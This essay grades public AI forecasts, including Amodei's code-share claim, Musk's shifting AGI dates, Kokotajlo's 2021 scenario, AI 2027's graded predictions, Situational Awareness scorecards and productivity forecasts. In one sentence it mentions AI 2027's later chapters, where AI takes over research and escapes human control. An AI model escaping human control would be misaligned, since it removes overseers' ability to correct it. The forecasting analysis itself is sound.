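| Hassabis, 2025 | "Maybe" a cure for all disease with AI's help | About 2035 | Open |

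### When AI wrote 90% of the code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). A photo caption on an article by Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, changed "may" to "will". Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, and that AI would make them more productive for as long as they did.

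Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The natural reading is everyone's, but *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, graded the prediction on Anthropic's own code, which is an easier test to pass. About a month after the deadline, Redwood estimated that AI was writing around half of the lines Anthropic merged (added to the code its staff share). A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the whole company might have been close to 90% if throwaway scripts counted. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed that to "many teams".

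Later figures, which measure different things, come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Fortune (2026), Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and two EconoTimes articles, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) and *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

| Date | AI's share | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
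| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged at Anthropic |
| About October 2025 | Around 50% | Lines merged at Anthropic, by Redwood's estimate |
| 2025 | 42% | Code that AI wrote or "significantly assisted", by the guesses of people in a survey of 1,149 technology professionals |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | All of Anthropic, according to a spokesperson |
| January 2026 | 29% | Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code |
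| April 2026 | 75% | New code at Google, up from 50% the previous fall |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged at Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 40% | Proposed changes on GitHub that began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March |

On the strictest count, Anthropic could confirm only that Claude had written more than 80% of its code eight months after the deadline. Its leaders were saying 90% or more by then, but they included scripts and experimental code. The company thinks the lower figure is conservative because its records miss some of the lines Claude writes. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and none of the broader figures is close to 90%.

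Redwood interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that this would happen within six months. It did not, so the forecast gets a logarithmic score of −1.05, compared with −0.69 for a 50% forecast. That is a modest penalty for a bold claim. Redwood was bothered more by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than by the miss.

The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. Other software automatically generates some of the remainder, so people are probably typing less code than they used to, but AI's share could have reached 80% even if they weren't. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In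 a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, and the company thinks that is somewhat high too. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a much lower figure for a more demanding measure, the share of work that Claude "leads".

Amodei accepts part of this. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". He said it was different from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which was different again from companies needing 90% fewer engineers. His newer promises are about the tasks. At Davos in January 2026, by Fortune's account, he said that AI might be six to 12 months from handling most of them. He estimated to Patel that AI would be able to code from start to finish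 in one or two years. If these predictions come true and someone outside Anthropic confirms it, they will count for more than the earlier one.

### Musk's moving date

Musk has named at least five dates for AI that matches or surpasses people. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year", and that AI as a whole would exceed all of humanity in five years. In 2025 he expected digital superintelligence that year or the next. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, he extended the claim to all fields and moved the date to the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

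Marcus complains that Musk repeats one prediction and quietly pushes back the date. The complaint is mostly fair for the period since 2024. In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk's target date moved back by 24 months, so the promised wait shrank from 20 months to 16. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero around the end of 2035. This isn't a forecast, but it shows how little readers can learn from a target date that moves back almost as fast as time passes.

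Musk's forecasts follow a less clear pattern than Marcus suggests, though. His first forecast named the latest year, 2029, and may yet prove his most accurate. He also hedged in April 2024, with "my guess" and "probably", before saying "for sure" in 2025.

One of Musk's reasons in 2024 was that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year. In September 2026, he told a G20 meeting that output of AI chips was growing by 40% to 50% a year, according to *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two figures aren't directly comparable because newer chips are faster, but chips would have to become about seven times as fast each year for the second rate to match the first.

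At the same meeting he said that AI could program at "Stockfish level" as early as 2027, meaning that human developers would have no more chance against it than people have against the chess program Stockfish. This is a better prediction than "anything digital" because a contest could test it. He also expected a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person. When Marcus asked Rodney Brooks, a veteran robotics researcher, about the robots, Brooks called the idea a "hallucination".

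### OpenAI, Altman and Hassabis

OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries were too cautious. It expected "very small" discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but a significant one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

Altman's claim about AGI is harder to grade because he didn't define the term, and his own company could announce that it had arrived. In his latest remark, from an interview published around September 1, 2026, he said that a year earlier he hadn't thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, and "now I think it may happen". That is even harder to grade, because "may happen" can't turn out wrong. Marcus calls Altman's account of his earlier view a whopper, because 13 months earlier Altman had been saying that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements don't conflict, because a system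 could match a person with a PhD without being superintelligent.

Hassabis was more careful. His test for AGI is whether a system can come up with an important hypothesis. He explicitly excluded proving one that people had already proposed, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count. In 2025 he gave a timeline of three to five years. His remark about disease sets a clear standard with the word "all", but he qualified it with "maybe" and "or so". Those qualifiers would make it hard to call the remark wrong in 2035, even if it were unfulfilled.

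### Less famous enthusiasts

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025, most of them by people who didn't run AI companies. She marked Marcus's prediction about his bet with Miles Brundage correct and one other partly correct. Nine of the ten wrong predictions overestimated AI. In the tenth, Taylor herself had underestimated how well reasoning models would handle a word puzzle.

Some of the nine were close. A user called teortaxesTex expected that by the third quarter of 2025 there would be a model as good as OpenAI's o3 that could run in 256 gigabytes of memory. In the fourth quarter, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that scored about as well. Others were far off. One person predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%.

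Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from it. Suppose 100 people expect a breakthrough, with their dates spread evenly over the next 20 years, and it arrives in year ten. The group is right on average, but a collection of one-year predictions would include only the five people who expected it within 12 months, all of them wrong. Collections of company leaders' predictions have the same bias, because an executive who says "perhaps in 15 years" seldom makes the news. One of Taylor's readers proposed collecting every prediction made by the 100 most prominent commentators, which would reduce the bias but not remove it.

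Enthusiasts will probably do better on her list for 2026. Eric Schmidt, whose optimism about mathematics Marcus had dismissed as fantasy, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and he was about right. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026. By METR's measure, models passed eight hours early that year at a 50% success rate, but at 80% the best result in May was about three hours. He didn't give a success rate, so the prediction can be defended as right or wrong. The list will still include bad misses. One person saw "zero chance" that AGI, in the sense of AI that can do all jobs, would not arrive by the end of 2026, a forecast that, taken literally, will soon get the worst possible logarithmic score, minus infinity.

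### When late is as bad as wrong

Aidan McLau, another of the enthusiasts on Taylor's list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, within 11 months after his deadline. McLau's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.16 for the LEAP panel's experts, whose median forecast was 60% by 2040. His forecast was still more useful than theirs. A mathematician who believed him would have been ready a year too soon, while one who relied on the panel might have planned a career around problems that AI was about to solve.

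When a prediction hasn't come true by its deadline, nobody can tell yet whether the forecaster misjudged the technology's speed or misunderstood the technology itself. A grader therefore has to mark it "missed" and be willing to change the grade later.

Amodei's claim shows how a late forecast can become more useful over time. Seven months after he spoke, the share was about 50%, so his 90% was 40 points too high. If Anthropic's "low single digits" means 3%, a forecast of no change would have been about as bad, at 47 points too low. By May 2026, the share was above 80%, so he was less than ten points off, while "no change" was off by more than 77. A student choosing a degree in March 2025 would have done better to believe him, but a manager who cut the programming staff that September because of his date would have acted too early.

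Musk allowed about 20 months for Tesla to have a million robotaxis, most of them customers' cars converted by a software update. Wadhwa and Marcus were still waiting for them in June 2022. Tesla's first few robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, 74 months after the promise, with employees riding along. By then, someone who had bought a Tesla in 2019 to earn fares would have owned a six-year-old car that had never earned any. When a delay is this long, the forecast is useless to people who made decisions based on it, even if the technology eventually works.

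### Who gains from a prediction

Marcus argues that reporters should question Musk's motives, as political reporters question a candidate's, because his forecasts miss so often and always in the direction that helps his share price. Most reporters just repeat the forecasts instead. Musk has also passed up chances to show that he believes his own forecasts. An investor named Damion Hankejh offered to raise Marcus's $1 million bet on the April 2024 forecast to $10 million, according to *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

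Critics also have an interest in what they claim. Marcus's post about Musk invites readers to subscribe to his newsletter, and a critic who reported good progress would lose part of his audience. Redwood Research depends on people taking the dangers of AI seriously. Such motives are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it's false. They are more useful for deciding which evidence to trust, because a finding is more credible when it goes against its source's interest. Redwood, for example, believes that AI is becoming dangerous but still found that Amodei had exaggerated its progress. Anthropic published a figure for merged code that was lower than the one its leaders had been quoting.

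Commercial motives also explain less than Marcus suggests. The pseudonymous enthusiasts on Taylor's list made predictions that were too early, like Musk's, and most of them had no share price to protect, though they may have wanted followers. Salesmanship can't explain OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" for 2026, since a company trying to impress investors would be very unlikely to promise so little.

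## Detailed scenarios graded against events

A few people, most of them risk advocates, have written scenarios that describe several years of AI progress in order, including what the systems can do, what they cost and how governments react. These scenarios give a grader dozens of claims to check, some of which the writer included only to continue the story.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known early scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote an imagined history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as true, and so on up to 2026.

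In his story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and the hype is "insane" by 2023. By 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. They have models write notes to themselves, and they combine the models into "bureaucracies", in which one component passes work to another. AI assistants that can do serious paid work arrive in 2026.

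That is close to what happened. The notes resemble the step-by-step reasoning of models such as o1, and the bureaucracies resemble today's agents. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, adds that Kokotajlo was also right to expect revenue in 2023 to cover the cost of training the largest models within about a year. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

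In 2025 a reader graded 35 of the claims about 2022 to 2024, using the categories that Arb Research had used for Asimov.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The grader's totals for the last two columns were 8 and 6, but the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. The share of claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a scenario builds on the one before. The grader thought the technical claims had held up better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated the technology.

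Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, according to the grader, while Asimov's averaged 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo's graded predictions were for no more than about three years ahead. The grading took roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who wrote a later scenario with Kokotajlo. The result is a good sign, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

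Detailed scenarios also have no obvious baseline. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. The demand is fair, but a critic who wrote no scenario in 2021 can't meet it now.

### Chips, Diplomacy and propaganda

Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened and AI helped design chips. Most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted no effect on economic growth by 2026 and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Both examples are about software and the economy, so they don't answer Collier's point about factories.

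Kokotajlo also predicted that by 2025 AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and that training on games would produce useful agents. In 2022 an AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well against people who didn't know they were facing a machine. Developers instead produced useful agents by training models on programming, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo was right about agents and roughly right about the date, but wrong about how they would be trained. He now thinks he should have roughly calculated the cost of having a model process video games and how little revenue that would bring in.

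He was most wrong about propaganda. In the story, Russia and others use language models to fill social media with political content by 2024. Political campaigns poll people to learn which material changes their opinions, then train models to produce more of it, and chatbots steer users toward "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into four territories under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. American Mormons run a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment processor.

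China and Russia already controlled much of what their citizens saw online in 2021, so the bold part of the forecast was a split within the West, which didn't happen. Kokotajlo says he had assumed technology companies would keep moderating political speech from a left-wing perspective until conservatives built their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, many left-wing users stayed, and several companies became more neutral or supported Donald Trump.

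Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed this one, but also that the effect of AI propaganda might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. Even if that is true, the forecast was wrong, because it included a separate payment processor for conservatives, which nobody could hide. Experiments have since shown that chatbots can be very persuasive, but that falls far short of the divided internet he predicted.

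### How AI 2027 got a grade of 65%

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* under the name AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and ends up with machines far more capable than people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team had later dates. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. Most of the team should therefore have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than the scenario.

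AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the scenario's predictions with a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. The multiplier for valuation is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

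| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

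The coding benchmark was the clearest miss. AI had made only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress.

AI Futures Project averaged the measures within categories and then took the mean or median of the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, or "roughly 65%". A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it thinks computing power is a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That reasoning seems right, and the lower figure was also less flattering to the group.

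Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software, got the lowest grade, with a pace of only 17%. In replies to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because AI Futures Project had changed its mind about the starting point. Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it, so the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, according to the group, uplift had risen to about the scenario's starting value. To take invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 while the true figure rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift's pace would be zero despite that growth, because it had only just reached the scenario's first value.

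Time horizon has two results because the group published a graph whose curve didn't match its own forecasting model. Progress was slightly ahead of a central curve from the model (1.04) and well behind the one on the graph (0.66). The first figure is the right one for grading the group's reasoning. But readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the group told the public.

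### Two regradings later in 2026

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Part of the rise may come from a change in the list of predictions. They dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and those about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. The new figure is probably a better guide to mid-2026, but the difference between the two doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

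The August review also covered the parts of the story without numbers. AI Futures Project judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The group had seen no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects or making computing power a high priority, as it does in the story. But the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by about seven months, close to the six in the scenario. The largest numerical error was on public concern, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase.

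The estimate changed again in November. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that its progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8), which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

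This finding supports the scenario but counts against the group's later forecasts. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of its members' models put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast gets a logarithmic score below −3.2, worse than Todd's −2.7 for the Millennium Prize problem. The story from April 2025 would then have come closer than a detailed mathematical model built with 16 more months of evidence.

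The evidence is also hard to check, and it covers only one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. If the true factor were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI 2027 would not be behind reality on this measure.

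The scenario team's forecasts have moved almost as much as the grades. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole group thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slowed development. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a date that moves this far within a year should be treated as having a wide margin of error.

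In February the group had also listed what *AI 2027* implied for the end of 2026, which makes it harder to adjust the next grading after the fact.

| Measure | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion between them by July, so the larger had at least $50 billion |
| Leading company's value | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November |
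| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | About 1.7 times for all AI progress at Anthropic, which is harder to achieve |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | About three hours in May |

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power, and faster software research does little to increase computing power. If each contributes half of the progress, making software progress 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. An overall speedup of 1.7 times in the third row would therefore be ahead of schedule.

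The prediction that the time horizon would reach three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December looks like a miss. To get there from METR's May result, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so this prediction may never be clearly graded. The predicted figure also depends on which curve is used. One from the group's newer model, also meant to represent the speed of *AI 2027*, reaches about a working year by the same date, roughly 17 times as long.

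### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner 2024). He expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and algorithms to become more efficient at the same rate. Together these would multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year. He thought this growth, plus further gains from turning chatbots into agents, would produce another jump as large as the four-year one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high school student.

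Two evaluations appeared in 2026. In March, Anthropic's Claude did the substantive analysis for Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026). Claude also helped with *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which was published in June and graded eight claims.

| Claim | Verdict in June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
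| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment heads toward a trillion dollars | Ahead of his forecast |
| Open models fade, leaving the US with a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI research speeds up explosively between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

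The two evaluations agree on most points, but they are far from independent, because the second used the first's figures and both relied on Claude. The label "on track" is also somewhat loose. An earlier audit that the scorecard cites found the growth in effective compute "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. That is as much as either of the two drivers of effective compute grows in a year.

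Both evaluations marked Aschenbrenner down on revenue. His scenario had it reaching $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and Harris found at most $60 billion in March. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months still to go. The reader was right to want to wait, because on the most generous reading, Todd's July total for OpenAI and Anthropic means the forecast came true almost exactly on time. The forecast fails if a single big technology company had to earn the $100 billion. beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026) quotes Ed Zitron's figure of $37 billion for Microsoft's AI business in the spring, more than 70% of it from OpenAI.

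The claim about open models, which anyone can download and run, has become less accurate over time. In June the scorecard put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading American models, at a fraction of the price. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open Chinese model, ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 in one set of scores.

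The very best models are still proprietary and investors are paying a lot for that lead, as readers of the scorecard pointed out in Aschenbrenner's defense, but his policy advice needed more than a lead. He wanted laboratories to guard their secrets as a matter of national security, so that rivals couldn't get the same abilities. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy does little more than delay that rival. Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as American companies allege, but that would be another way for rivals to gain those abilities. The scorecard promises to reopen the verdict if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

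One of Aschenbrenner's most alarming predictions may never be graded, because the leak he predicted could stay secret. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as writing that the US would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. A reader of Harris's evaluation saw no sign of a state-sponsored theft, and another replied that the public wouldn't necessarily know about one yet.

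In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dubach (2026) sorted the predictions by subject and found that eight about technology and infrastructure had come true, while eight about politics and the economy had failed. The successes included the shortage of electric power and the turn to American natural gas to supply it. Dubach concludes that vivid stories with specific dates work well for things that follow steady trends, such as investment totals, and badly for elections and political coalitions. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and the China section of *AI 2027* fit this pattern, except that Kokotajlo was wrong about chip factories, which are infrastructure.

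### Biological anchors

Not all of risk advocates' long-range forecasts have been too fast. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, whose later yearly forecasts did well, estimated when companies could afford "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Cotra began with an estimate that the human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. She then used biology to guess how much computation it might take to train a machine with similar abilities. Her lowest estimate was the computation one brain does while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Other estimates, based on how much data neural networks of a given size need,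 lay in between. She gave each estimate a weight, then projected when falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would make the required computation affordable.

Because the range spans 17 orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on the weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that little can be inferred from the brain's consumption about what an engineered system will need. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress has been the easiest part of the model to check. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, reducing it by a factor of three to six over five years. At Aschenbrenner's rate, which Harris's evaluation found slightly too low, the five-year factor is about 300.

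The best evidence in 2020 came from image recognition, where the computation needed had been halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose her low figure because she expected slower progress toward transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could test an image classifier directly, but couldn't test improvements on a system that nobody was able to build. Language models largely removed that obstacle, because they were general enough that making them more efficient was also progress toward transformative AI. Companies hired thousands of people to do that work.

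The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change the forecast date considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is ten orders of magnitude of compute away, and that better hardware and bigger budgets close half an order of magnitude a year. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years, the wait is about 16 years. At Aschenbrenner's faster rate, it is ten years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

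Kokotajlo noticed early that Cotra's projections were too slow, but he didn't speed them up enough. His 2021 essay made them about 50% faster, which meant better algorithms would cut the compute needed tenfold by 2025. The essay still got the order and rough timing of events right, so its success didn't depend on that number.

### Why a good story is wrong somewhere

If a scenario makes 35 independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. The chance is higher if the claims are related, but nobody should expect a scenario to be right throughout. Readers tend to overestimate the chance because vivid details make a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

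Kokotajlo defends scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasts. He told Collier that writing down every step sometimes reveals a gap, and sometimes shows that an outcome he had dismissed follows naturally. It can also raise questions nobody has asked. He thought about how companies would train chatbots to talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached a year when people would be asking them. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to flatly deny having feelings and later to give more nuanced answers, which is partly what happened.

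AI Futures Project also forecasts from *AI 2027* by assuming that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the pace so far. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace puts the automation of programming in mid-2027, while 60% puts it in early 2028. The method also assumes that the later chapters are as sound as the early ones. Enthusiasts also expected most of what *AI 2027* described for 2025, so its success there does little to support the chapters in which AI takes over research and then escapes human control. Kokotajlo accepts that the scenario covers more technological changes than his 2021 essay and should be harder to get right.

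Self-grading adds another difficulty, because the forecasters choose the measures, the weights and the comparison curve. For 2025, the choice of weights alone could have moved the grade from 65% to 84%. AI Futures Project published its spreadsheet, reported both time-horizon figures and admitted that its prediction about companies' written rules for AI behavior was already true when it was made. Its verdicts on claims without numbers are easier to question. It said that the race between US companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of no more than two months, but a reader pointed out that it hadn't said who was ahead. The figures for the end of 2026 aren't in yet, so an outsider still has a few weeks to set the weights before anyone knows which ones would give the scenario a higher grade.

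## Predictions about revenue, productivity and jobs

The scenario writers mostly predicted AI's capabilities and how much companies would spend on it. Economists have tried to predict how much richer AI would make the rest of the economy, and the two best-known forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Two forecasts of growth

In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, for ten years. Compounded, that would leave productivity about 15% higher. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, reached a far smaller figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem, which in outline is

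productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Using inputs from existing studies, Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and equipment) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In round numbers, if AI cuts costs by 13% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.65%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the increase in GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over the same period.

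Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect. Goldman's economists thought AI could ultimately automate about 25% of labor tasks in advanced economies. With that share and the same 13% saving, Acemoglu's formula gives 3.25%. With a 40% saving, it gives 10%. The formula covers only savings on individual tasks, so it would miss much of the benefit if AI led to new kinds of products or faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that Acemoglu's wider framework includes other channels, such as AI making people better at the tasks they keep.

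| Forecast | Predicted effect | When it can be judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Just under 1.5 points a year on US labor productivity growth | Ten years after "widespread adoption", which has no date |
| Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* | A measurable effect on US GDP from 2027, reaching 0.4 points of growth by 2034 | From 2028 |
| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% on total factor productivity over ten years | About 2034 |

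None of these deadlines has passed. Goldman's larger forecast may never have a clear deadline, because its ten years start when adoption becomes widespread, and people can disagree about when that happens.

### What the 2026 figures show

Either side can cite US productivity statistics in its favor, depending on the period it chooses. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annual rate for that quarter alone. Over the whole year to the same quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An annual rate of 3.6% amounts to 0.9% in one quarter, which leaves 1.2% for the other three together, or about 1.6% a year. The strong quarter may be the start of faster growth, but growth over the previous three quarters was ordinary.

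The full-year figure also matches the average since the end of 2019 calculated by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. That makes the February headline of Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, look premature. The article reported the view that a doubling in 2025 marked the start of AI's "harvest phase". The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also came to see signs of AI in the national data after a large upward revision in March. Someone grading the predictions a few weeks earlier, using the unrevised figures, would have reached a different verdict.

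Federal Reserve staff are more doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that generative AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who is more pessimistic still. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity didn't drive the growth of 2024 and 2025 and has fallen in 2026.

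Furman told Yicai that AI had perhaps added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. This is a rough guess, but if it's right, AI has already produced much of the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. At the rate Goldman predicted, the same gain would take about four months. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI supplied most of that extra point, Goldman's prediction would be much closer than Acemoglu's.

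National statistics can test Goldman's forecast better than Acemoglu's smaller one. A decade of extra growth at Goldman's rate would be obvious, but Acemoglu's estimate comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which nobody could detect in a series that moves by two points between quarters.

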